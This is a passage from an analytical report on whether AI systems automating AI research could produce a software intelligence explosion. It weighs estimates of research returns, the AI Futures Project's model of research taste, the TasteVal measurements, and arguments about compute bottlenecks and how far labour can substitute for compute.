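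### Separating researchers from compute

Statistics can separate two influences only if they have changed in different ways. In Erdil and colleagues' analysis of the US economy, research input and productivity rose almost in step, with a correlation of 0.974. As a rule of thumb, a correlation of ρ multiplies the useful number of observations by 1 − ρ², so the 67 years of data were equivalent to only about three for estimating λ and β separately. The ratio r was easier to estimate, but only on the assumption that research had an effect. The estimated effect of the measured number of researchers on productivity was not statistically significant at conventional levels (p = 0.13).

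In AI, the number of researchers and the amount of compute have grown together, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed to software progress. OpenAI's growth after it released ChatGPT in November 2022 shows how much the estimated returns depend on the answer. Its spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the training efficiency of language models grew about threefold.

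The relative importance of compute and labour has to be estimated from other data, such as spending. In a competitive market, each input's share of spending should match its contribution to output. OpenAI's 2024 budget included about $1 billion for research compute and $700 million for salaries, which makes compute's share 59%. That share rises to about 75% if the calculation counts only research staff and includes their equity and a broader set of research costs. Two-thirds is a middle value between these estimates.

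1. Compute doubled 1.88 times a year and staff 1.23 times. With weights of two-thirds and one-third, research effort doubled 1.66 times a year.
2. Software efficiency doubled 1.59 times a year, so r was 1.59/1.66, or 0.96.
3. If the company could no longer add chips, only the labour third of research effort could grow. That would reduce r to 0.32.

The same two-thirds reduction would lower Epoch's computer vision estimate from 1.44 to 0.48. If Davidson and Houlden had reduced their figure by two-thirds at this step instead of by a quarter, their median would have been 0.53. The size of this reduction is the largest disagreement about r, and the historical data do little to resolve it.

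The OpenAI calculation also has weaknesses. It assumes that software has improved at a steady rate, and it ignores research outside the company. OpenAI draws on academic research, and staff and compute have probably grown more slowly in academia than at AI companies. Including academic research would lower the estimated growth of research input and so raise r. However, outside ideas may not be very useful if nobody has shown that they work at the scale of leading models.

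In reply to the general objection, Eth and Davidson argue that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs. If researchers could train a system like GPT-3 on a laptop, anyone with a laptop could run experiments of that size. Fixed hardware might then support a growing number of experiments, but this helps only if experiments of a constant size remain informative as the leading models improve.

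### What counts as research input

A count of researchers can be too narrow or too broad. For chess programs, one could count only the people who work on the best engines, or everyone who works on game-playing software. In a young field, the narrow count usually grows much faster because it starts from a smaller number, so it gives a lower estimate of r for the same improvement in software.

Counting papers or their authors raises similar problems. The Transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models, uses "residual connections", which came largely from computer vision. Counting only language papers would miss that work, but adding all vision papers would bring in a lot of irrelevant research. Publications are also a poor measure of the workforce that trains models inside companies, and the average researcher may have become better or worse over time.

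Researchers may also join a field because it looks promising. Some of the progress that seems to come from extra researchers would then be due to the good opportunities that attracted them. Economists usually deal with this by finding a variable that affects progress only by changing the amount of research. Erdil and colleagues looked for such a variable in chess but did not find a suitable one.

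### How fast software has improved

The rate of software progress, the other half of the ratio, is just as uncertain. Epoch estimates a doubling time of 8 months for language models, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. Eth and Davidson cite a faster estimate of 3.6 months, from an informal analysis of the price of running models of constant quality. Davidson and Houlden assume 3 months for software as a whole.

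| Doubling time | Improvement in a year | Doublings in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.8-fold | 0.9 |
| 8 months | 2.8-fold | 1.5 |
| 5 months | 5.3-fold | 2.4 |
| 3.6 months | 10-fold | 3.3 |
| 3 months | 16-fold | 4.0 |

The yearly gains at the two ends differ by a factor of nine. When r is estimated by simple division, it is proportional to the number of doublings per year, so for the same growth in research input it would be 4.7 times as high at the fast end as at the slow end. The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Prices also reflect hardware costs and sellers' profits, and the 3-month figure includes improvements made after the main training run. A forecaster who starts with a fast rate like this one would count post-training gains twice by also raising r for them.

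The rate also depends on the size of the system. Erdil and colleagues point out that an innovation may save a larger share of the compute in a large application than in a small one. Suppose a new training method halves the compute needed for a small model but reduces it by 90% for a model a thousand times larger. A company that adopted the method while moving to the larger size would record a tenfold gain in efficiency, but it would have gained only a factor of two with its original chips. The rest of the gain required both the new method and the extra hardware, so crediting all of it to software research exaggerates what researchers could do without more chips.

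Neither of the usual ways to measure efficiency fully solves this problem. One is to compare systems at a fixed level of performance on one benchmark, which is simple but provides little information about larger models or other tasks. The other is to fit a statistical model to many systems, which produces an average that depends on the model's simplifying assumptions. Most such studies also report a single rate for a long period, so they cannot show whether progress has sped up, as it may have when companies began to train reasoning models.

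### Applying the equation outside its range

Even with better data, the equation may not apply to fully automated research. Jones designed it for a whole economy, in which the number of researchers and productivity grow by a few percent a year. After full automation, research input could grow by several factors of ten within a few years, and no historical data cover such a change.

The equation sets no limit on how much research people or AI systems can do in parallel. With enough researchers, it allows any amount of software progress in five minutes, but in reality some experiments take days and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. Modellers can add a limit by making the benefit of extra researchers depend on the current level of software. But this more realistic equation has more unknowns, and there is already too little data to estimate the simpler one reliably.

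The equation also treats better AI as more researchers, whereas an intelligence explosion would involve smarter ones. Davidson and Houlden use a factor of 2 to try to convert between the two, but the conversion could change r in either direction. A small increase in intelligence might be worth many extra researchers, which would raise r. But if r is meant to measure growth in intelligence, that growth has probably been much slower than growth in effective compute, which would lower r.

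### Experiments that could narrow the range

Experiments would probably add more than further analysis of the same historical data, which is unlikely to separate these effects. A company or research institute could run them by controlling which algorithms, data and computing budgets its researchers use.

An institute could randomly assign different compute budgets to comparable groups of researchers and measure how much each group improved an algorithm. This would remove the historical link between having more researchers and having more chips. If groups with small budgets made nearly as much progress, Davidson and Houlden's reduction of a quarter would look reasonable. A large difference would support the lower estimates. Existing statistical studies of how well labour can replace compute conflict, depending on whether useful experiments must grow with the size of leading models.

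Researchers could develop improvements on small models and test them on progressively larger ones. If the gains carried over reliably, they could learn a lot from small experiments. The same tests on past innovations would show which saved a similar proportion of compute at every size and which became valuable only with more hardware.

Training old and new algorithms on both old and new data would show how much of the measured progress came from better data. If most of it did, a software explosion might be less likely, because AI systems would keep needing better data. They might be able to produce it themselves by filtering existing data, checking answers, inventing new problems and building environments for reinforcement learning. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* argues that data shortages would slow such an explosion but not stop it.

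Researchers can also look at where important software advances came from, which requires no new training runs. If most came from the companies with the most compute, that would suggest compute was the scarce input. If they came repeatedly from the same few people, wherever those people worked, research skill might matter more.

Very few organisations have enough compute to test whether an improvement works at the frontier, which takes as much as a frontier training run. Outsiders can run smaller tests, but the results may not hold at the scale where automated researchers would be working.

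## Estimating the returns from how fast AI research taste improves

The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model also compares feedback with difficulty, but estimates the feedback from improvements in AI research taste. The model measures taste by the value a researcher gets from each experiment, with the median researcher at a leading AI project set at 1. A researcher with a taste of 2 learns as much from one experiment as the median researcher learns from two. The AI Futures Project considers this a more natural unit than the one used by Davidson and Houlden, who convert every improvement in AI into a number of extra parallel workers.

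### The loop in equations

The model follows a single AI project around a loop.

1. Training compute multiplied by software efficiency (S) gives effective compute, which determines how capable the project's AI systems are.

2. More capable systems take over more of the coding. The labour on each coding task is G = H + ηA, where H is human labour, A is the computing power that runs AI coders, and η is their efficiency at that task. η is zero until AI can do the task, and afterwards it grows as a power of effective compute. Total coding labour is L = (average of G^−2)^(−1/2), which gives most weight to the tasks with the least labour.

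3. With diminishing returns to parallel work, the useful amount of coding labour is only L^0.5. A hundred times as much labour is worth a tenfold increase in coding speed.

4. Coding labour and experiment compute (C) together determine experiment throughput, the rate at which the project gets experiments done: X = [w × (C^0.65)^−0.155 + (1 − w) × (L^0.5)^−0.155]^(−1/0.155). The weight w sets the importance of compute relative to labour.

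5. Research taste is T = 3.7^(z/3.1), where z is the number of standard deviations above the median researcher. Someone at the 99.9th percentile is 3.1 standard deviations above the median and has a taste of 3.7. For AI systems, z rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute.

6. Research effort is taste multiplied by throughput, E = T × X.

7. Effort improves software according to Jones's equation, dS/dt = S^(1 − β) × E. Better software raises effective compute, and the loop starts again.

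The exponents of −2 and −0.155 correspond to elasticities of substitution of 0.33 and 0.87. Both are below 1, so a shortage of one input limits what the others can achieve.

Few of the default values come from measurements. The AI Futures Project describes some parameters as grounded in data and the rest as intuitive guesses. To set the throughput equation, the developers estimated how much human researchers would gain or lose if their compute changed tenfold, or if they had unlimited coding labour. Their 90% interval for the speed-up from unlimited coding labour is 2x to 201x. The taste values come from expert judgement, and the group's survey of how taste varies among researchers had only 12 respondents.

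### Why taste would drive the acceleration

Once AI systems write all the code, a project with fixed hardware can increase L enormously while C stays the same. If w is 0.63, even unlimited coding labour would increase throughput only about 20-fold. The first hundredfold increase in coding labour would multiply throughput by 2.1, the second by 1.8 and the third by 1.6. With a million times its original coding labour, the project would complete experiments only six times as fast.

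Taste multiplies throughput, so it is not subject to this cap. If AI systems choose experiments that are twice as informative, research effort doubles however scarce compute is. Doubling experiment compute, by comparison, would raise throughput by at most 57% (2^0.65). The AI Futures Project therefore expects better taste to be the main cause of a software intelligence explosion, if there is one.

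It uses the term "taste-only singularity" for the case where taste could sustain the acceleration by itself. After full automation, with no additional compute and no further improvement in coding, each doubling of uplift would take less time than the one before. The definition ignores the limits of intelligence. In the group's simulations, these limits slow progress somewhat but usually have little effect on when superintelligence arrives.

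Taste may depend on compute more than the equations imply. Human researchers develop it largely by seeing how experiments turn out, and what they learn becomes less useful as the field moves on to new methods. If AI systems have to learn taste the same way, a shortage of experiments would slow the growth of T as well as X.

### The median case

Whether a taste-only singularity happens depends on the gap in taste between top and median researchers, how fast AI taste rises with effective compute, and the difficulty exponent, β. The first two determine the feedback exponent, m, which here is the number of times taste doubles when effective compute doubles once. With hardware fixed, effective compute doubles whenever software efficiency does, so this m plays the same role as in the general test.

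The median values are m = 0.248 and β = 0.315. They come from the parameters of Eli Lifland, one of the model's authors.

- A gap of 3.7 is 1.89 doublings of taste. At 0.248 doublings of taste per doubling of effective compute, AI needs 7.6 doublings, or a 200-fold increase, to go from the median researcher's taste to the top researcher's.
- Each doubling of software raises taste, and so research effort, by 19% (2^0.248). To keep software improving at the same rate, effort would have to rise by 24% (2^0.315).
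- The ratio r is therefore 0.79, and the formula for the doubling ratio gives b = 2^(0.315/0.248 − 1), or about 1.2.

If the first doubling of uplift took six months, the next three would take 7.2, 8.7 and 10.5 months. Better taste alone would not produce a singularity in this case, although the project could still speed up by adding chips.

The median is not far from the threshold. If AI crossed the gap between median and top researchers with a 64-fold increase in effective compute instead of a 200-fold one, m would equal β and the doubling time would stay constant. The inputs are uncertain enough that 38% of the AI Futures Project's simulations have a taste-only singularity.

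Davidson and Houlden's median r of 1.2 falls on the other side of the threshold. But each method's distribution includes the other's median, so the two methods conflict less than their headline results suggest. The AI Futures Project considers its value of β fairly favourable to acceleration. It is cautious mostly because of the second input, how fast AI taste improves.

### Inferring the speed from other skills

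The AI Futures Project had no measurements of AI research taste over time when it built its model, so it looked at how quickly AI had moved through the human range on various other measures. If AI typically goes from median to top human performance after a certain increase in effective compute, its research taste might improve by the same amount after a similar increase.

This inference could be wrong in either direction. Taste may improve more slowly than other skills, because developers can train AI quickly on skills with immediate, automatic scoring, whereas the value of a research direction may stay unclear for months. A sample made up of skills that AI has already mastered would also leave out the ones where it got stuck. On the other hand, researchers at a leading AI project are highly selected, so the gap between the median and the best of them may be narrower than the human range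 on a test taken by the general public, and AI could cross it sooner.

The forecast has also done poorly on timing, at least for the part of taste that anyone has measured. With the December 2025 settings of Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the model's authors, the forecast was that AI systems would reach the taste of the median AI company researcher in about May 2030. By September 2026, an AI model had already outperformed human experts at designing experiments on small research problems.

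### Doubts about the taste scale

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, had several doubts about how the model represents taste after discussing it with its developers. One concerns the exponential in step 5, which gives an AI nine standard deviations above the human median a taste of 3.7^(9/3.1), or about 45. Kwa has no idea whether such an AI could really find ideas that much better, since no human comes near that level.

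The model's forecasts depend on this range. One of its milestones is the superintelligent AI researcher, a system whose lead over the top human researcher is twice the top researcher's lead over the median researcher. That puts it 9.3 standard deviations above the median, with a research taste of about 50.

The developers replied that the full model includes limits on taste, which make it grow more slowly than an exponential, and that the exponential is a good approximation near the human range. Their 12-person survey gives some support to the second point, because it implies that a standard deviation is worth about as much between the 90th percentile and the top as between the median and the top. But the respondents were judging differences between people, so their answers aren't evidence about AI systems far above the best human. If extra standard deviations became less valuable there,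 m would fall below β and the acceleration would stop, perhaps well short of superintelligence.

Kwa also questions how the model combines the taste of different researchers. In the model, while humans are still involved, AI systems replace every researcher with worse taste than theirs, and the project's overall taste is the average taste of the resulting group. If an AI with median taste replaced everyone below the median, the average would rise by only 12%. Kwa suspects that the best few researchers contribute much more than their share of this average because they set directions for everyone else.

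If he is right, projects already get much of the benefit of their best people's taste, and an AI that matched those people would add less than the model implies. The developers agreed that a plain average was not ideal and said they had run out of time to change it. The averaging method affects how much AI speeds up research before full automation, but not the comparison of m with β afterwards, when AI systems supply all the project's taste.

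Another of his doubts is that the throughput equation may underestimate progress, because its parameters describe human researchers. A superhuman researcher might find ways to run each experiment with less compute, or coordinate thousands of copies better than any manager coordinates people.

Kwa later built a simpler model without superhuman taste. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) extrapolates current growth in compute and algorithms under deliberately conservative assumptions. In most of its simulations, research output is 300 to 3,000 times higher by 2035. Superhuman taste may therefore not be necessary for very rapid progress over a decade. But the model assumes compute keeps growing, so its results are not evidence of an explosion on fixed hardware.

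### Measuring taste directly

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), from the AI evaluation organisation P-Zero Research, measures one part of taste, the ability to design experiments and interpret their results. It separates this ability from coding by dividing each project between two AI agents. The model being tested acts as the Researcher, which describes experiments in general terms and reads reports of the results but cannot write or run experiment code. The Coder, which is always Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, carries out the experiments on one Nvidia H100 chip. A run ends after 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours overall, whichever comes first.

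The eight tasks include selecting training data, fine-tuning language models and predicting human preferences. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the details secret so that developers cannot train on them. They recruited 24 experts to direct the same Coder within the same limits. Some of the experts had recently worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The best human attempt at each task became the baseline.

A model's compute multiplier is the chip time the expert needed to reach a given score divided by the chip time the model needed. If the expert took 40 hours and the model 20, the multiplier is 2. The multiplier measures savings in time rather than in the number of chips. This suits the AI Futures Model well, where doubling taste also halves the time a given advance takes.

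The multiplier rose from 0.03 for GPT-4, released in 2023, to 2.30 for Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the 20 models tested. The 95% interval for Opus 5.5 is wide (1.15 to 4.37), mainly because results differed greatly between tasks. The trend is clearer, with the multiplier doubling every 14 months until December 2025 and every 3.0 months after that (interval 1.7 to 5.0 months).

Final results improved much more slowly. Jaffe and Sherburn also compared the scores that models and experts had reached by the end of their runs, regardless of how long they took. By this measure, models' performance relative to experts doubled every 14.6 months, with no significant acceleration over the period. Extra hours usually bring smaller and smaller gains, so a model that matches the expert's result in half the time may finish only slightly ahead. The compute multiplier is the better input for the AI Futures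 Model, which already accounts for diminishing returns through β, but a three-month doubling time for taste does not imply that the quality of research doubles as quickly.

Preventing the models from writing code does not seem to have lowered their scores on the test. Opus 4.8's multiplier was 0.80 when it did the whole job alone and 0.84 when the work was divided.

### How the forecasters changed their estimates

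P-Zero shared early results with the AI Futures Project before publication, and the forecasters updated their parameters in August 2026. The slope in the table is how many standard deviations AI taste improves with a fixed amount of progress. Since m is proportional to the slope times the logarithm of the gap, the last two columns follow from the December median, with β kept at 0.315.

| Forecaster | Slope | Gap between top and median | Implied m | Implied b |
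|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, December 2025 | 2.1 | 3.7 | 0.25 | 1.21 |
| Lifland, August 2026 | 2.3 | 4 | 0.29 | 1.07 |
| Brendan Halstead, August 2026 | 2.69 | 4.35 | 0.36 | 0.92 |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | 3 | 4 | 0.38 | 0.89 |

The evaluation led Lifland to raise both of his values and also influenced Halstead's. Kokotajlo left his unchanged because his slope was already higher than theirs. These modest differences put the three forecasters on both sides of the threshold. The values of b are only a guide, because each forecaster has his own estimates for the other parameters. Kokotajlo's full simulations gave a 51% probability of a taste-only singularity.

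After the evaluation, Jaffe and Sherburn put their own estimate into Kokotajlo's version of the model. They first expressed it in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's measure of general AI capability, which has recently risen by about 15 points a year. They estimated that the compute multiplier doubled every 4.6 points after December 2025, whereas Kokotajlo's parameters implied that taste doubled about every 8 points. Using their estimate raised the probability of a taste-only singularity from 51% to 88% and moved the median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028.

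They call this a naive extrapolation, not a forecast. A probability of 51% suggests that Kokotajlo's median r is close to 1, so under his other assumptions r equals 1 at roughly one doubling every 8 points. At one doubling every 4.6 points, r would be about 1.7 and b about 0.75. But the 95% interval for the measured rate runs from 3.1 to 8.8 points, so it includes 8. Before December 2025 the rate was one doubling every 15.7 points, which gives an r of about 0.5. The higher probability therefore depends on a rate measured over about nine months continuing for years.

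Jaffe and Sherburn also put their estimate into an economic model of self-improving AI by Tom Cunningham and colleagues. With taste left out, the feedback in the model was too weak for software progress to sustain itself. With taste improving at the measured rate in a fully automated company, the feedback was strong enough across most of the plausible range for the return to better AI researchers, which is also uncertain. If a third of research spending still went to humans, it was strong enough only in the upper half of that range, and nowhere in the range once experiments took more than about 30% of spending.

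### How far the measurement applies to frontier research

Every TasteVal task provides a fast and reliable score, which researchers at AI companies often lack. To test the effect of this, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method in four tasks. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. Both multipliers fell by similar proportions, which suggests that messier problems might lower the level of AI taste without slowing its growth, but two models are not enough to establish a trend.

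The models also had little success with original ideas. Another AI model classified 540 of their final submissions by novelty, and none included a component that was new to the literature. Most of the less successful runs adjusted a known recipe, while the better ones usually combined existing methods. None of the human submissions contained a new component either, so 40 hours on one chip may be too little to invent one. But the recent trend may not last if further progress on such tasks requires new ideas.

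Some of the models' remaining weaknesses look easier to fix. The strongest human experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result. More spending might also help, since an average run cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with a human expert. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 think at length between experiments, its efficiency rose by an estimated 38%, but the uncertainty interval included zero.

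A researcher who can predict the result of an experiment doesn't need to run it, which would be especially valuable if hardware were fixed. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) studies such predictions as a way for research agents to choose which experiments to run with limited compute. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their evaluation. The best models closed about half the gap between the error of a simple guess (that the score would match the previous one) and the lowest error that random variation allows. Predictions have improved steadily since the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo, the oldest model tested, but on the current trend models would close 90% of the gap only in late 2030.

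### Choosing what to work on

TasteVal gives every researcher the same problem, so it does not measure how well they choose problems. AI has done less well in studies of that choice. *rTaste* (2026) reviews blind comparisons in which experts rated research ideas from language models as more novel than ideas from human researchers, but the advantage disappeared when other researchers carried the ideas out. It also describes a study in which models judging research proposals were strongly biased towards approval. Ratings of ideas are therefore a poor substitute for the results of testing them.

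Anthropic published *TASTE*, a test of whether models can tell which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer. It includes only pairs on which the researchers tended to agree. Human experts chose the preferred proposal 77% of the time, while models did little better than chance, according to *rTaste*. One reader objected that the experts had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and that the models had done little reasoning and no web searches. Both might therefore do better with more effort.

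*TastyBench* ranks papers by how quickly they gain citations instead of relying on expert judges. It then tests whether models can predict which approaches will prove valuable. Citations are a rough measure of value, because papers on fashionable subjects can attract them without speeding up later research.

The contrast between designing a study and choosing its question also appears outside AI research. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared AI systems with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies than his but mostly failed to come up with better questions.

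When Jaffe and Sherburn calculated the 88% probability, they assumed that problem selection improves as fast as experimental design. Suppose instead that only design keeps improving, and that the two skills contribute equally to taste, so that taste is the square root of their product. Taste would then double every 9.2 points on Epoch's index instead of every 4.6. That is slower than Kokotajlo's assumption of a doubling every 8 points, and the probability of a taste-only singularity in his model would likely fall below one half.

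## Checking whether experiments and training runs would hold progress back

Cognitive labour can keep growing on a fixed stock of chips as software improves, but research also needs compute for experiments. Tom Davidson calls this one of the strongest objections to an SIE in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a Forethought research note, although he does not find it convincing. The objection has five steps.

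1. Better AI software comes from experiments, because researchers can't work out from theory alone which methods will succeed.
2. Experiments need compute, and the supply of compute is fixed.
3. Extra labour can make each experiment more informative, but only up to a point.
4. Research effort therefore reaches a ceiling, however many AI researchers there are and however clever they become.
5. Ideas keep getting harder to find, so once effort stops growing, progress slows down.

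The dispute is mostly about step 3 and the height of the ceiling.

A ceiling on research effort would end the acceleration but could still allow a large burst of progress. Suppose that β is 0.4, so that at constant effort each doubling of software efficiency takes 32% longer than the one before. Suppose also that human researchers would take six months to achieve the first doubling, which means they would improve software 3.4-fold in a year. If automation immediately raised effort to a ceiling of six times the human level, software would improve about 50-fold in the first year. With a ceiling of 32 times, it would improve about 2,000-fold. Neither case is an SIE, because each doubling would still take longer than the last.

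### How far labour can replace compute

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. Economists usually build it into this formula:

F = [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

F is research effort, K is research compute, L is labour and γ is the weight on compute. F, K and L all start at 1. When σ is 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1 − γ).

Suppose that labour grows from 1 to 1,000 while compute stays at 1, and that the two inputs have equal weights (γ = 0.5). If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1 and F = 1/(0.5 + 0.5/1,000), which is just under 2, so a thousand times as much labour only almost doubles research effort. The table gives the same calculation for other values.

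| σ | Effort with 1,000 times the labour | With 1,000,000 times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 17 | 88 | 512 |
| 1 | 32 | 1,000 | No limit |
| 2 | 266 | 250,000 | No limit |

The ceiling also depends on the weights. At σ = 0.9, raising compute's weight from a half to two-thirds lowers the ceiling from 512 to 38. The ceiling of about 20 in the AI Futures Model comes from a formula of this kind.

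Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, put this formula into Jones's equation and work out when software efficiency would grow explosively. They assume that AI can do all the research and that compute is fixed.

- If σ is above 1, λ must exceed β. This is the simple test, with no deduction for compute.
- If σ is exactly 1, (1 − γ)λ must exceed β.
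- If σ is below 1, β must be negative, so ideas would have to get easier to find as software improved.

With λ at 0.6, β at 0.4 and equal weights, an explosion occurs only in the first case. Whitfill and Wu consider the condition for the third case fairly implausible because, if it held, even a constant number of human researchers would produce an explosion.

The threshold at 1 describes what happens in the very long run. If σ were 0.99, the formula would limit acceleration, but with equal weights the limit would be about 10^30. A forecaster interested in the first year or two needs to know how far σ is below 1.

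### What AI companies' spending implies

Whitfill and Wu estimate σ from how companies respond to prices. Compute has become much cheaper relative to staff. If a company always buys the cheapest combination of the two for the research it wants to do, then

ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/p) + a constant

where H is the number of employees, w is the wage and p is the price of compute. With a σ of 2, doubling the relative price of labour would lead a company to use four times as much compute per employee. With a σ of 0.5, it would use only 1.4 times as much.

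The data consist of 27 observations, each for one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Staff numbers come from the business database PitchBook, training compute from Epoch AI, and compute prices from the cost of renting chips. Whitfill and Wu took some of the wages from financial statements and estimated the rest from sources such as job adverts and salary websites.

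The baseline estimate of σ treats raw compute as the input. The alternative uses the number of experiments a company could run at nearly the scale of its leading models, calculated as research compute divided by training compute. As those models grow, each of these experiments needs more compute.

| Data used | σ with raw compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2.58 (0.66) | −0.10 (0.42) |
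| 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.63) | −0.77 (0.57) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.42) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.81) | −0.01 (0.42) |
| All, with compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 (0.12) | −0.13 (0.16) |

The numbers in brackets are standard errors from simulations. A negative σ is impossible in the theory, but the main negative estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without more experiments. The baseline estimate instead suggests that labour can easily replace compute.

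The same history can support both conclusions. Suppose, for example, that wages double, the price of compute falls by three quarters, staff numbers double, and research compute and training compute each grow a hundredfold.

1. Labour becomes 8 times as expensive relative to compute, and compute per employee rises 50-fold. The company has responded strongly to the change in price, and σ is ln 50/ln 8, or 1.9.
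2. Each near-frontier experiment now needs 100 times the compute at a quarter of the price, so it costs 25 times as much. Relative to wages, its price has risen 12.5-fold.
3. The company can run as many of these experiments as before, but it has twice the staff, so experiments per employee have halved. That is a weak response to such a large rise in price, and σ is ln 2/ln 12.5, or 0.27.

More data of the same kind would not settle whether raw compute or the number of near-frontier experiments is the right input. Companies don't publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assume that it was always a third of training compute, based on one news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Under that assumption, the two rise together and the number of near-frontier experiments never changes. Data constructed this way are likely to favour near-frontier experiments, as the results seem to do.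 Whitfill and Wu note that adding the size of training runs to the analysis should not change the estimate if raw compute is the right input, yet it changes it completely. They warn that the estimate based on near-frontier experiments could be badly wrong if the true proportion varied.

Whitfill and Wu describe their checks as giving qualitatively similar results, but calculating compute prices differently moves the baseline σ from 2.58 to 0.89, across the threshold. The staff counts also include people who do no research, and some third factor could have raised both wages and compute use. The study does show that the answer depends heavily on whether useful experiments have to grow with the leading models.

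### The case that labour and compute are complements

Epoch AI has argued that σ is probably below 1. It knows of no good estimate for AI research, but notes that inputs often complement each other elsewhere in the economy. It cites a 2014 study by the economists Oberfield and Raval, which estimated the elasticity between labour and capital in American manufacturing at 0.7. Epoch AI thinks a value this low would stop a software singularity before efficiency had improved tenfold. Forethought could not reproduce the tenfold figure, but the ceiling of about 5 in the table shows why any acceleration would be brief.

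Davidson has been told that economic estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which corresponds to σ between 0.45 and 0.87. With equal weights, these values imply ceilings between roughly 2 and 100. He gives several reasons not to apply these estimates directly to AI.

Most of the estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by only about a factor of two, whereas automation could change it by many orders of magnitude. Nobody has tested the formula over such a range, which is a good reason to distrust the low ceilings it predicts, but the true ceiling could also be even lower.

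Studies over longer periods also tend to find higher elasticities. Jones has suggested that businesses first struggle to use extra workers, then invent production methods suited to them. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could reorganise their work in days or weeks. But if the new methods need testing in large experiments, faster thinking would not speed up the reorganisation much.

The economic studies measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. In an early survey by Lifland and Kokotajlo, the median guess among eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times faster if everyone at a company were as good as its best employee. A gain of that size with no extra chips would exceed the ceiling for σ = 0.7. But the figure is a guess, and it concerns differences between people.

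Davidson's most direct argument is that low values of ρ imply implausibly low ceilings on the speed-up. After talking to AI researchers about what unlimited cognitive labour could do, he considers a maximum speed-up below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible. He concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, which puts σ between 0.83 and 1. Sceptics dispute how high the ceiling is, and Davidson acknowledges that they could simply accept a low one. He later accepted another argument against low values of ρ, which is that the ratio of labour to compute in AI has already changed by factors of ten without either input halting progress. He finds this less persuasive if the second input is near-frontier experiments rather than compute.

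At the opposite extreme, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that algorithmic progress depends on experiment compute alone. As they point out, this assumption rules out an SIE. They forecast METR's time horizon, the length of software task that AI can complete with a given reliability. In their model, halving the growth of compute also halves the growth of the time horizon. AI would reach 50% reliability on month-long tasks in 2029 if compute kept growing at its past rate, but in 2033 if compute growth slowed as OpenAI's spending projections imply.

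Whitfill and colleagues check part of the model against two families of language models, and in each family the time horizon rises fairly steadily with training compute. This supports the link between training and capability but isn't evidence about how researchers find better algorithms. When they add human researchers to the model, halving compute growth reduces time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The difference is small partly because OpenAI's staff grew only 1.6-fold a year, so it doesn't show how much a sudden thousandfold increase in labour would achieve.

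### Ways to need less compute

If experiments on small models could replace those on large ones, a fixed supply of compute would allow many more experiments. Eth and Davidson point out that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. But predicting how a known method will perform at a larger scale is easier than choosing between unfamiliar methods whose ranking may change with scale.

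Experimenting on small models would change the conditions for a software intelligence explosion only if AI systems kept getting better at drawing conclusions from them. If researchers can always learn what they need from models a thousand times smaller than frontier models, they can run a thousand times as many useful experiments, but this is a one-time increase. Whitfill and Wu show that such a fixed reduction in the compute each experiment needs leaves the conditions for an explosion unchanged.

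Past discoveries offer some evidence about whether algorithmic progress depends on large experiments, but researchers disagree about how to read it. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, an Epoch AI guest post by a member of a University of Chicago team, reports that the largest algorithmic advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. One reader objected that the three largest advances on the team's list had all first appeared at very small scale. The reader also criticised the team's own tests because the only method that counted as dependent on compute was multi-query attention, which the team judged by prediction error although its purpose is to make models cheaper to run. But an advance that first appeared at small scale may still have needed testing at large scale before companies would rely on it.

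Better software also reduces the compute needed for experiments at a given capability level, so Forethought argues that the sceptics are wrong to treat the number of experiments as fixed. But the number of near-frontier experiments does not increase if the company also uses these efficiency gains to make its leading models more capable.

Davidson replies that software progress did not slow over the past decade, even though the world could run fewer and fewer near-frontier experiments because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of AI compute. This is a strong argument against a σ near zero, unless researchers were the scarcer input during that decade. In that case, hiring more researchers would have sustained progress, and the shortage of experiments would start to slow it only once AI labour became abundant.

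AI researchers could also choose experiments better. Eth and Davidson expect them to find bugs before using any compute, combine results from every earlier experiment and stop a run as soon as its outcome is clear. Jaffe and Sherburn's measurements partly support this. On small tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 reached the experts' results in less than half the chip time. But once a company wastes no compute on faulty or unnecessary runs, further gains must come from better ideas about what to test.

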